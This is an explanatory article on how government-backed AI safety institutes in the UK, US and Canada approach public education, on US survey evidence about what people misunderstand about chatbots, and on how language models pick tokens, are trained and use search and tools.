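# Public Education About How AI Works as a Goal of Government-Backed AI Safety Consortia

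## What are government-backed AI safety consortia, and why would they teach the public?

Since November 2023, several governments, including those of the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and Singapore, have set up AI safety institutes or similar offices. An AI safety institute is a government-funded body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. An AI safety consortium is a broader group of universities, companies, charities and public agencies that a government convenes or funds to work on AI safety. The work is mostly technical, but some of the people who lead it also want the general public to understand AI better.

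Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, co-directs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that he wanted the institute to help the general public understand the capabilities of AI systems much better and know, to some extent, how the systems work and how they can benefit society. His narrower goals for the programme were to teach Canadians to use AI safely and responsibly, and to ensure that the public has an appropriate perception of the technology and its likely impact. He also wanted researchers and policymakers to learn what Canadians expect of AI.

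Lowey was paraphrasing, so the exact wording may not be Papernot's. Still, the qualifier "to some extent" is consistent with Papernot's remark on the same occasion that even AI developers have a very low understanding of how general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, operate. Anyone teaching the public how AI works therefore has to rely on a science with large gaps.

### Who belongs, who pays and what powers they lack

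Canada set up a small government institute supported by a research network. In the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the industry minister announced an initial budget of $50 million over five years (Canadian sums here are in Canadian dollars). The federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, houses the institute. The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, carries out research projects that ministers direct, on subjects such as cybersecurity. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that funds researchers in many fields, received $27 million to run the other research programme, which Papernot leads with Catherine Régis, a health-law scholar at the Université de Montréal.

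CIFAR leaves the research to its partners, which Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, described as research institutions across the country, particularly the three national AI institutes (Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton). A research council with members from these bodies guides the programme. Grants are typically $100,000 for a project of up to a year and as much as $700,000 over two or three years for a network of researchers. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, put the first year's total at $2.4 million for 12 projects involving more than 55 experts. The projects Davidson highlighted would protect or inform people without giving them lessons. Mila is developing safeguards for vulnerable users of companion chatbots, another team is building a system that helps civil society groups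 detect disinformation campaigns, and the Vector Institute tested the reliability of 11 leading models.

The American consortium is much larger and is organised differently. It is convened by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In its call for members, NIST (2023) asked organisations to contribute expertise, models, data or products, or to offer infrastructure and space for workshops. Each member signs a cooperative research agreement with the agency, and individuals cannot join. The group grew from about 200 members to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. MeriTalk reported that they included state and local governments, nonprofits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. FedScoop found that NIST had shared no public record of the consortium's meetings,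 goals or accomplishments, so it is hard to establish what the members did together, and the official notices are the main evidence of the consortium's purpose.

Neither the Canadian programme nor the American consortium can order a company to change or withdraw a product. The Canadian institute funds research and informs policy options but has no regulatory authority, as Lowey reported. A bill that would have set broad rules for AI in Canada died in January 2025, when the prime minister prorogued Parliament. Members of the American consortium draft guidelines and feed them into a standards process that the private sector leads. NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium.

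The British institute has more money and closer access to the companies, but the same limit. In the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers stated that the new body was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Now called the AI Security Institute, it reports £66 million in annual funding, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before their release. Because it can test models but cannot forbid them, it has little to work with except its findings, so it matters a good deal who those findings are meant for.

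### How prominent the public is in the founding documents

The British paper goes further than most in naming the public as an audience. The department gave its institute three core functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to drive basic research on safety, and to facilitate the exchange of information. For the third, the institute would open channels with policymakers, international partners, companies, academia, civil society and, last on the list, "the broader public". The department explained that technical complexity, competition between firms, legal issues and safety concerns had left wide "insight gaps" between what companies, governments, academics and the public knew about advanced AI. The institute would begin to close those gaps by testing and studying models, and would share its findings "appropriately" with the public and others.

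That is a commitment to publish, but the department did not promise courses or school materials. One of its more concrete ideas about the public was a process for academics and ordinary people to report harms from AI systems, so that government would learn from them rather than teach them. The AI Security Institute now describes a narrower audience for its work, saying that it informs governments so that they can keep the public safe. It presents people outside government as those it protects, and other researchers as users of its open testing tools.

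Ten founding members, nine countries and the European Commission, launched a joint body in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) undertook to help "governments and society" understand the risks of advanced AI. "Society" is as near as the members came to the public. They set four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems;
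- common practices for testing them;
- shared approaches to interpreting the tests;
- inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

The inclusion priority does involve sharing information "in an accessible and collaborative manner", but the information is for countries, partners and stakeholders, so that more of them can take part in the science.

Canada's papers are less consistent. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute describes its goal as making sure that governments are well placed to understand and act on the risks of advanced AI. But its listed activities include guidance "to AI developers and users and to the public" on those risks and how to address them, and it has begun a blog for researchers, evaluators and the public. The funding agreement behind Papernot's programme runs to March 2029. Its public record, in Innovation, Science and Economic Development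 Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, says the department expects its $27 million to produce scientific knowledge and skills, collaboration among institutions, knowledge resources on AI safety for policymakers, highly qualified personnel who stay in the field, and "knowledge transfer". Read generously, "knowledge transfer" could include teaching the public, but the department doesn't say so, and nothing in the published list would let an auditor mark the programme down if the public learned nothing. However, Lowey reported that Régis gave an assurance that funded projects would include plans for spreading results beyond the scientific community.

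In the United States, NIST's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), lists nine tasks. Most concern guidelines, benchmarks, test environments, secure development and the authentication of digital content. Two come close to education. One is to develop guidance and criteria for the skills of the AI workforce, such as identifying risks and testing systems, which would serve professionals. The other is to explore "how humans make sense of and engage with AI in different contexts". Research of that kind would study the public rather than teach it, though it would be useful to anyone designing a public course.

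Members described their hopes in NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, a collection of 126 statements, most of them a paragraph long. Two statements mention teaching people outside the member's own students or staff, and both describe work the member already did. The Grefenstette Center for Ethics at Duquesne University said it had educated communities about the ethics of technology, and LA Tech4Good, a nonprofit, said it teaches individuals and communities to use data responsibly. The University at Albany and Emory University wrote about educating students, and the company SandboxAQ looked forward to helping train the American workforce. No member proposed that the consortium itself teach the public. Even the New York Public Library, which provides free access to knowledge, wrote that it was joining to help establish methods that promote responsible use.

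The count is a rough measure of priorities because it relies on publicity statements from fewer than half of the members, but it is consistent with the official notices. Members mention trust very often in their statements, and they nearly always expect it to come from better standards and testing.

In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its emphasis towards measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI. The change followed the renaming, a year earlier, of the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. (The Center's initials, CAISI, are by coincidence also those of the Canadian institute.) NIST announced six task groups for the reorganised consortium:

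- A group on testing, evaluation, verification and validation writes "zero drafts", which are early versions of standards for judging whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
- A group on annotation supports a tool kit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- A group on evaluation and measurement methods identifies the gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation and ranks them.
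- A group on bias and the limitations of generative AI works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and susceptibility to attack.
- A group on documentation cards produces standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- A group on chemical and biological security, which NIST is reviving from the earlier consortium, shares methods of evaluation relevant to those dangers.

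None of the six has the job of educating the public. The generative AI group is to study weaknesses that ordinary chatbot users would want to know about, but NIST says the group's purpose is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. (A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece.) The documentation cards might one day help careful buyers, as food labels do.

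The amended agreement also restricts what members say publicly about the consortium. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, a member may describe the consortium only in one approved passage, may repost NIST's announcements, and must send any opinion article about the consortium to the agency for clearance. A member university can still teach the public about AI, though it would do so in its own name.

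Canada has since given the teaching to a separate program. When the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched a national AI strategy in June 2026, he gave the safety institute a larger role in evaluating AI models and announced a National AI Literacy Initiative to offer entry-level training to all Canadians. The AI minister launched the initiative in September, according to Friesen's *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy* (2026). The next international agreement kept this division. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promised joint work on standards, information-sharing and technical cooperation between their institutes. They also promised to share lessons on "domestic resilience", a phrase that could cover public awareness, but they did not commit to educating the public.

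The aim Papernot described is real but peripheral to what governments asked these bodies to do. Some of the mandates cover publishing for general readers. Where a government wants the public taught, as Canada's now does, it has set up a separate programme.

### Three meanings of "public education"

People who call for public education about AI can have quite different lessons in mind.

One kind of knowledge is how the systems work. People would learn, for instance, that a chatbot runs on a language model, roughly how a company trains such a model, and why a fluent answer isn't necessarily a fact the chatbot looked up. Papernot qualified this part with "to some extent".

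Public education can also cover what AI systems can and cannot do. A person can know that chatbots sometimes invent references, or that a cheap program can imitate a relative's voice, without knowing how either happens. This knowledge goes out of date quickly because capabilities change from one model to the next. A safety institute has the most to offer here, since its main work is testing capabilities and safeguards. The "insight gaps" in the British paper concerned capabilities, safeguards and effects on society, and the department did not mention how the systems work.

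A third is how to use the systems, including how to phrase a request, what private information to leave out, and when to check an answer and against what. Papernot's goal of educating Canadians in safe and responsible use belongs here. The literacy initiative, for which the Prime Minister of Canada promised practical courses and modules for particular sectors, largely belongs here too.

The whole field is usually called AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills needed to recognise AI, judge its outputs, use it sensibly and decide when not to use it. This definition mostly concerns what people can do with AI, and it includes how AI works only so far as that helps them judge or decide. Researchers can test how much it helps. A programme that only teaches office workers to write good prompts cannot fairly claim to have taught them how AI works or where it fails.

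### Three reasons for teaching the public

Officials and researchers have offered three reasons for the effort, often in the same speech.

One reason is that misplaced trust can cause harm. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a reliable database may act on a false one, and someone who does not know that software can fake a voice may send money to a fraudster. Too little trust can also cause harm, if a person ignores a correct warning. On this view, an educator would want people to have calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable a system is on the task at hand. Papernot's "appropriate perception" seems to describe a similar goal. The risks the Canadian institute studies include impersonation and fraud, and for those at least, the potential victim's own knowledge is an obvious defence.

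The democratic reason is that limits on AI are political decisions. Voters and their representatives will have to judge proposals such as requiring companies to test their models before release, and they can hardly do so if only the companies know what the models do and what the tests measure. Parts of this argument appear in the founding documents. In her foreword to the British paper, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that AI is a human product that people have the power to shape and direct. NIST called in 2023 for "guardrails informed by community stakeholders", and Papernot wanted policymakers to learn what Canadians expect. Canada's government consulted the public before it wrote its 2026 strategy and received more than 11,000 submissions. But none of these bodies fully explained how knowing more about AI could give citizens control over it, and officials develop this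 reason the least of the three.

They are much more explicit about adoption. At the launch of the Canadian institute, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said of AI, "If you want people to adopt it, they need to have trust." Darpan's *Feds launching research institute for AI safety* (2024) reports this remark and his warning that without adoption the country would squander the potential of new technologies. A few months later, Régis told her audience that people will not take up AI if they do not think it is safe. The British department also expected safer AI to "pave the way for increased adoption".

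In these early statements, trust was to come from safer systems, and teaching was hardly mentioned. By 2026 the Canadian government was also treating public knowledge of AI as a source of trust. When Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the federal AI strategy, he said that Canada ranks near the bottom of countries in AI training, literacy and trust, according to CFJC Today's *New $2.3B federal AI strategy looks to close ‘adoption gap’* (2026). His government wants to raise adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034, partly through free training. The argument is now that people who understand AI will trust it more, and that people who trust it will use it more. Surveys and experiments can test both claims.

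The three reasons can call for different lessons and different measures of success. Suppose a retired man takes a free course at his library, learns how often chatbots get drug doses wrong, and decides to keep asking his pharmacist. If the goal is to reduce misplaced trust, the course has worked. If the goal is to help people take part in democratic decisions, it may also have worked, provided he now has a view on how the government should regulate medical chatbots. But if the goal is to increase adoption, the course has not worked, because he would be counted as someone who does not use AI.

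## What do people get wrong about AI systems?

Anyone designing a course on AI needs to know what the learners already believe. Psychologists call a person's understanding of how a system works, whether right or wrong, a mental model. Researchers have asked people how AI produces its answers, how often those answers are right, whether it has anything like a mind, and what it can do. All the surveys and experiments below took place in the United States, so a Canadian or British programme that relied on them would have to assume that its public is similar.

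### How a chatbot produces an answer

In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, surveyed people about what happens when they ask a tool like ChatGPT a question. About 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. If each person could choose only one answer, about two-thirds chose a wrong one. A language model composes its reply piece by piece, and the same question can get a different reply the next time.

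The database answer is partly right, because many chatbots can search the web and write a reply from what they find. A user who has watched one list its sources has seen something like a lookup. The mistake is to think that the answer itself was already stored somewhere, perhaps after someone had checked it. Some respondents had probably never thought about the question and guessed, so the figures may overstate how firmly people hold these beliefs. But closer studies of users also find this confusion. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites research in which people mix up generating text with searching for it.

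### How often the answers are right

Most Americans know that chatbot errors are not rare, though belief in the database might lead people to expect few of them. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, asking how far they agreed with statements about AI's errors. The first two statements below are true and the other three are false.

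| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI may give you a wrong answer when you ask it a fact" | 65.6% | 25.2% | 9.3% |
| "Even when an AI gives a definitive answer, it might still be wrong" | 74.4% | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| "If AI is connected to the internet, it will never make things up" | 8.6% | 23.7% | 67.6% |
| "With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell you the truth" | 18.0% | 31.1% | 50.9% |
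| "AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way" | 14.9% | 36.4% | 48.7% |

On every statement, far more people were right than wrong. The false statements are the harder test, because people tend to agree with survey statements, and only about half answered two of them correctly. Almost one in five believed that a good prompt guarantees a true answer, and a course that teaches only prompt-writing could strengthen that belief. More than half (53%) had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real, but fewer (40%) said they knew what it means for AI to be "hallucinating", the usual word for making things up.

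Americans can sound even more sceptical when asked a general question. In a poll that Fortune (2024) reported before that year's presidential election, only 8% thought that chatbots' results were always or often based on factual information. Judging by these figures, too much trust does not seem to be much of a problem.

People seem to make mistakes when they judge particular answers from AI systems. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each of them 40 questions. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and others saw trivia. Each question came with a language model's answer, usually with an explanation, and participants estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and Google's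 PaLM2, all now old.

The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which chatbot users don't normally see. On multiple-choice questions, a model assigns a probability to each option, and the researchers took the probability of the chosen option as its confidence. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They could then check both the model's confidence and people's estimates against the correct answers.

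They did this first with a measure called expected calibration error. It puts the answers into groups by confidence, so that all the answers rated around 90% likely, for example, go together. In each group it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were in fact correct, and it averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

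Suppose someone gives six answers a 90% chance of being correct and four a 60% chance, and half of each group are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 40 and 10 points, so the error is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10, or 28 points. A person with perfectly calibrated trust would score zero. The "calibration gap" is the difference between the human error and the model's error. People's errors were much larger than the model's for every model, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy.

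The second measure is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants' confidence scored about 0.6. The models' internal confidence was therefore a fairly useful guide to which answers to doubt, but very little of that information reached the people reading them.

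Longer answers made this worse. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations and how sure they sounded. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind of response gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. But longer explanations didn't make them better at picking out the correct answers. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

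Steyvers and colleagues may overstate how overconfident people are in AI answers. They deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who assumed an ordinary mix of questions would have looked overconfident for that reason alone. Newer models also make fewer mistakes on questions like these. These factors are less likely to explain participants' poor score for telling right answers from wrong ones, because that score doesn't depend on how many answers were wrong.

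The polls and the experiment suggest that people can agree that chatbots make things up and still believe the answer a chatbot gives them. The comparison is indirect, because different people answered different questions. If it holds, most people who take a course that only warns them that AI can be wrong will already know that.

### Whether there is a mind behind the words

Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 US residents about whether ChatGPT could have subjective experiences, such as feelings and sensations. A majority granted at least some possibility that it could. The study concerned an early version of ChatGPT, but the tendency to attribute human qualities to AI hasn't obviously faded. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, nationally representative studies of the metaphors people use for AI have found that people increasingly see it as human-like.

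It is hard to say how much of this is error, because philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an AI system could have experiences, and somebody who grants "some possibility" may just be cautious. But the belief that a chatbot gets tired, or misses its user between conversations, goes well beyond the evidence.

People's views on moral agency are similarly muddled. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, only 20% agreed that generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or music) can distinguish right from wrong, yet 65% agreed that such systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. Some of them may have meant that the companies should answer for what their products do, since the wording allows that reading. A teacher whose class gave similar answers would want to ask what the students meant before correcting them.

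### What AI can do, now and later

People can also underrate AI. In *AI 101*, a guide for general readers, VandeHei (2026) wrote that most people use it as a better search engine or a tool for writing emails and see nothing special or scary in it. Heavy users have seen it build working apps and solve mathematics problems that nobody had solved. Much of the difference comes from agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking a trip instead of only describing how to do it. This is a journalist's observation, and he gave no figures for it.

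A large survey only partly supports it. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared US adults' expectations of AI with those of staff at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and published the study. A Korean summary of the work, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel, and Anthropic questioned 1,334 of its own employees. Both groups estimated when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize.

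The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about its future. By 2030, 39% of the public and 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery. The public figure excludes people who answered "don't know" (12% to 21%, depending on the question), so the share of everyone asked was closer to a third. The 39% figure may also be rising quickly, as it reached 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults.

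Anthropic's staff use the most advanced systems every day, so if most Americans were badly out of date about what AI can do now, one would expect the two groups' answers to differ more. Their agreement doesn't prove the public right, though, since employees may overrate the product they build. Among US adults who used AI in their jobs, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that a task took a quarter of the usual time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Different jobs and better tools could explain this gap even if neither group is mistaken.

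A clearer case of underrating AI concerns its independence. In a survey by Eom and colleagues, 41.5% of people agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and a third disagreed. Taken literally, the statement is false, because chatbots sometimes invent references without being told to. As agents take over longer tasks, users will need to know that a system can do things they never asked for.

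### Where the mistakes come from

Some misunderstandings come from the way chatbots write. When a person gives a long, orderly and confident explanation, it is often a sign that they know the subject. A language model can write such an explanation whether or not its answer is right, so the habit of trusting these explanations, which serves people well with a doctor or a mechanic, misleads them here. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI as We Describe It* that people approach language models with expectations formed by older technologies and by human relationships. That would explain why a person can treat a chatbot like a search engine one moment and like an acquaintance the next.

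Companies' design choices encourage both habits. According to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. A newly written paragraph in that position looks like something the search engine found. Companies also build AI into familiar software. In a survey of American language model users by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University in North Carolina, 41% of those asked had used AI features in a word processor and 61% had used them on social media.

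Developers also choose how confident an AI system sounds. Steyvers and colleagues found that people thought an answer much less likely to be correct when its explanation began "I am not sure". In cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, people estimated the answers' accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Part of what looks like public ignorance is therefore a failure of products to tell users when the model is unsure. Even when the wording matched, though, the participants' own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they didn't know enough about the subjects to replace the answers they doubted.

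News and social media seldom explain why AI systems produce bad information. Zhou and colleagues collected English-language material about language models and health from December 2022 to December 2024, and kept 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts. The coverage was mostly positive and became more so. When it mentioned risks, it usually described them as incidents of bad information, and it rarely explained that these occur because the systems generate new text. TikTok videos and Reddit posts gave risks particularly little attention. The study examined what people could have read and watched, so it is only indirect evidence of what they believe.

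Two experiments come closer to showing cause and effect, though their results seem to conflict at first. In the first, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. All three had the same narrator, introduction and primer on how models learn from data. One then presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described suitable tasks, and the last presented them as potential companions. All participants then rated how far language models have 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The companion video raised the ratings. The machine and tool videos neither raised nor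 lowered them, although they did affect trust and general feelings. The companion video raised ratings again in a second study of 604 people nine months later.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found that describing AI in human-like terms had little or no immediate effect on readers' views. Between January and May 2026, they gave most of their 815 US participants seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Some participants read articles with human-like wording, and others read versions with that wording edited out. For instance, the researchers changed a statement that nobody fully understands "how they think" to say that nobody fully understands the mechanisms. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who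 is to blame for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. A separate group read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views did shift, so the questions could detect a change.

Chen and colleagues changed the message, using a companion video that presented a language model as a potential social partner. Hou and colleagues changed only the vocabulary, and they asked about AI's place in society rather than its mental capacities. Marketing a chatbot as a friend probably affects beliefs about its mind more than a journalist's writing that a model "thinks". Years of reading such phrases might still have an effect, a possibility Hou and colleagues leave open. But on present evidence, educators should worry more about adverts for AI companions than about words like "thinks".

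### Disagreements that are not mistakes

Many of the best-known survey results about AI measure opinions, not understanding. Good Morning America reported a Pew survey in which 63% of US adults said AI is advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Facts about language models can't prove either answer wrong, because "too quickly" depends on what a person wants to protect and how much risk they will accept. The same is true of the 59% who told Eom and colleagues that using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should not be crossed.

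Forecasts are different because events haven't yet shown who is right. In the first wave of its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) polled nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. Job losses caused by AI were the most common fear, at 64%, and dependence on AI for thinking came second, at 56%. A course that listed these fears as misconceptions would take a side in a debate that economists and psychologists haven't settled.

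People who disagree with experts' forecasts about AI do not necessarily misunderstand it. In the expectations survey by Sacher and colleagues, Anthropic's staff and the public gave very different forecasts but reasoned alike about work. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The public seems to have started from a different guess about how fast AI will improve, rather than from a mistaken idea of what would follow. The staff's forecasts may well prove more accurate, but the staff are also predicting the success of their own employer.

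Experts share some of the public's concerns about AI. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports on a survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and a separate survey of AI experts. The experts were much more enthusiastic than the public and made different predictions, but both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short. On those points at least, lack of expertise can't explain the public's view.

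A single opinion often combines a factual belief with a value. A woman might object to a chatbot at her clinic because she thinks it reads from an out-of-date file, and also because she wants a person to be answerable for her care. An educator can correct her belief about the file, but she may still object because she wants a person to be answerable, and that isn't a misunderstanding.

### Which mistakes do harm?

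Mistaken beliefs about chatbots' minds are associated with the most alarming harms. Zhou and colleagues cite reports that connect chatbots with suicides and crimes, as well as discussion of "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that long conversations with a chatbot may feed. They argue that seeing a language model as human-like, or as a replacement for a human, can lead to such harm. The argument is plausible, but these reports can't show what the person believed about the system or whether a more accurate belief would have helped. Someone in distress may become attached to a chatbot even while knowing that it is a program.

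Misplaced confidence leads to harm more directly. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants went along with the model's answer 82% of the time, although the models were wrong on about half of the questions. Yet this hardly lowered their accuracy. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right on 39% of the same questions. They didn't know enough to do better alone, and the instructions limited them to their own knowledge and what the model told them. Overreliance should do the most damage where a person could have checked the answer, for example with a pharmacist or on an official website, but didn't.

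The link between harm and the belief that AI systems look up answers in a database is mostly an inference, though Chen and colleagues offer a little support for it. In their second study, people who had watched the video about language models as machines were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. But this is a laboratory result about one kind of flaw, and the table above shows that many people expect errors however they think the systems work.

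Underrating AI could be costly as well, as with faked voices, but the surveys of expectations did not measure losses of that kind.

Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, polled US adults in May 2026 and found that 39% of language-model users felt they were growing too dependent on the systems for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% had felt manipulated. Nobody tested whether the respondents' thinking had suffered. People can also become dependent on AI without being mistaken about it, as when a student who knows exactly how a language model works and how often it is wrong still lets it write an essay.

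## What would an accurate public explanation of AI say?

Most of the misunderstandings above concern chatbots, so an explanation for the public can reasonably start with the language models behind them. A short version might read like this:

> A language model is a very large set of numbers. A company adjusts those numbers, first with huge amounts of text and then with feedback and practice tasks, until the model is good at continuing whatever text it receives. A chatbot writes its answer one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from a range of likely ones. The company may also let the chatbot search the web, keep notes about its users and operate other software. Nobody can yet fully explain why a model gives a particular answer.

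A course with an hour to spare could fill in the steps.

### How a model picks its next word

The program first cuts the user's text into tokens, each of which is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A common word such as "capital" is usually a single token, while an unusual surname may take several. The program then turns each token into a list of numbers and puts the lists through many rounds of arithmetic. In each round, a step called attention adjusts each token's numbers using information from the tokens before it, so "bank" after "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" after "savings". Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Large language models* describes attention as the mechanism that lets models process language at scale.

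All this arithmetic produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The higher the score, the better the token fits as the next one.

Here is an invented example with only three possible tokens. After "The capital of Australia is", a model gives Canberra a score of 3, Sydney 2 and Perth 0. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p = exp(score) ÷ sum of exp(all scores)

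The expression exp(score) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power of the score. That gives 20.1 for Canberra, 7.4 for Sydney and 1 for Perth, for a total of 28.5. Dividing each by the total gives about 71%, 26% and 4%, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

The program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities. In a hundred tries, it would print "Canberra" about 71 times and "Sydney" about 26 times. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

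Suppose the model draws "Sydney". The following tokens have to fit a sentence with "Sydney" in it, so the model may add that the city has a famous harbour and is the largest in the country. Both statements are true, and they make the wrong answer more convincing. The user sees a well-formed reply and no sign that "Canberra" was almost three times as likely.

Developers can make the draw more or less random by dividing every score by a number called the temperature before applying the formula. At a temperature of 0.5, Canberra's share rises to 88%. At 2, it falls to 55%, and Perth's rises to 12%. Developers can also remove chance by always taking the top token, which in this example would give the right answer every time.

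Always taking the top token wouldn't help if the scores themselves were wrong. If the model had given Sydney the 3 and Canberra the 2, it would produce "Sydney" every time. A fluent error can come from an unlucky draw or from bad scores. Asking the same question again may expose an unlucky draw, but a model with bad scores will probably repeat its mistake, and the user may take the repetition for confirmation.

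### Where the scores come from

The scores depend on the numbers inside the model, which engineers call weights. At first the weights are random, and so is the output. A training program then runs the model on a vast amount of text and, at each token, calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the text continues with "Canberra", the penalty in the example is −ln(0.71), or about 0.34. If the text comes from a travel blog that mistakenly continues with "Sydney", the penalty is about 1.35.

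After each batch of text, the program changes the weights slightly to make the penalty smaller. When "Canberra" is the real next word, the change raises Canberra's score and lowers Sydney's and Perth's. How much each score moves depends on how far its probability was from the truth: 29 points too low for Canberra, 26 too high for Sydney and 4 too high for Perth.

The training penalty depends on how well a model predicts text, and false sentences in that text count as much as true ones. Models still learn many facts, because learning a fact helps them predict sentences about it. But they will score poorly on factual accuracy for subjects where the training text is sparse or often wrong.

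This stage, called pretraining, is still improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, tested on material from the company's own code. The average penalty had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

Companies then train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses. They also ask people to compare the model's responses, then adjust its weights towards the kind people prefer. Finally, they set it tasks in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result, and reinforce whatever led to success. This method has driven much of the recent progress in those two fields, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), but it is harder to use where success is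 poorly defined or slow to appear.

In the example, further training might change the scores to 5, 1 and 0, which would raise the probability of "Canberra" to about 98%. Training could also make the model more likely to reply "I'm not sure" to questions it tends to answer poorly. But if the people comparing responses prefer confident ones, training could make that reply less likely.

### What the product adds

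A chatbot is a product built around a model. The company puts its own instructions before the user's messages, and these instructions strongly influence the chatbot's tone and limits. Filters may block some requests and replies. The product may also store information about the user and insert it into later conversations.

Search also works by adding text. Suppose the chatbot finds a government web page about Canberra and places it before the question. The same model, with the same weights, might now give Canberra a score of 8 while Sydney and Perth stay at 2 and 0, which would make Canberra's probability 99.7%. If the page were a hoax naming Sydney as the capital, Sydney's score would rise instead. With search, accuracy therefore depends less on the model and more on the choice of sources, which users can at least inspect.

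*Six misconceptions about large language models*, by the psychologist Zhicheng Lin, cites a test called FreshQA in which search results improved the factual accuracy of GPT-4, now an old model, by 33% to 49%.

A model can use other tools, such as a calculator or a booking system, by writing a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model then continues. Agents repeat this loop many times, and each result affects the next action. The model is still choosing tokens throughout, but the software that acts on them can spend money or delete files.

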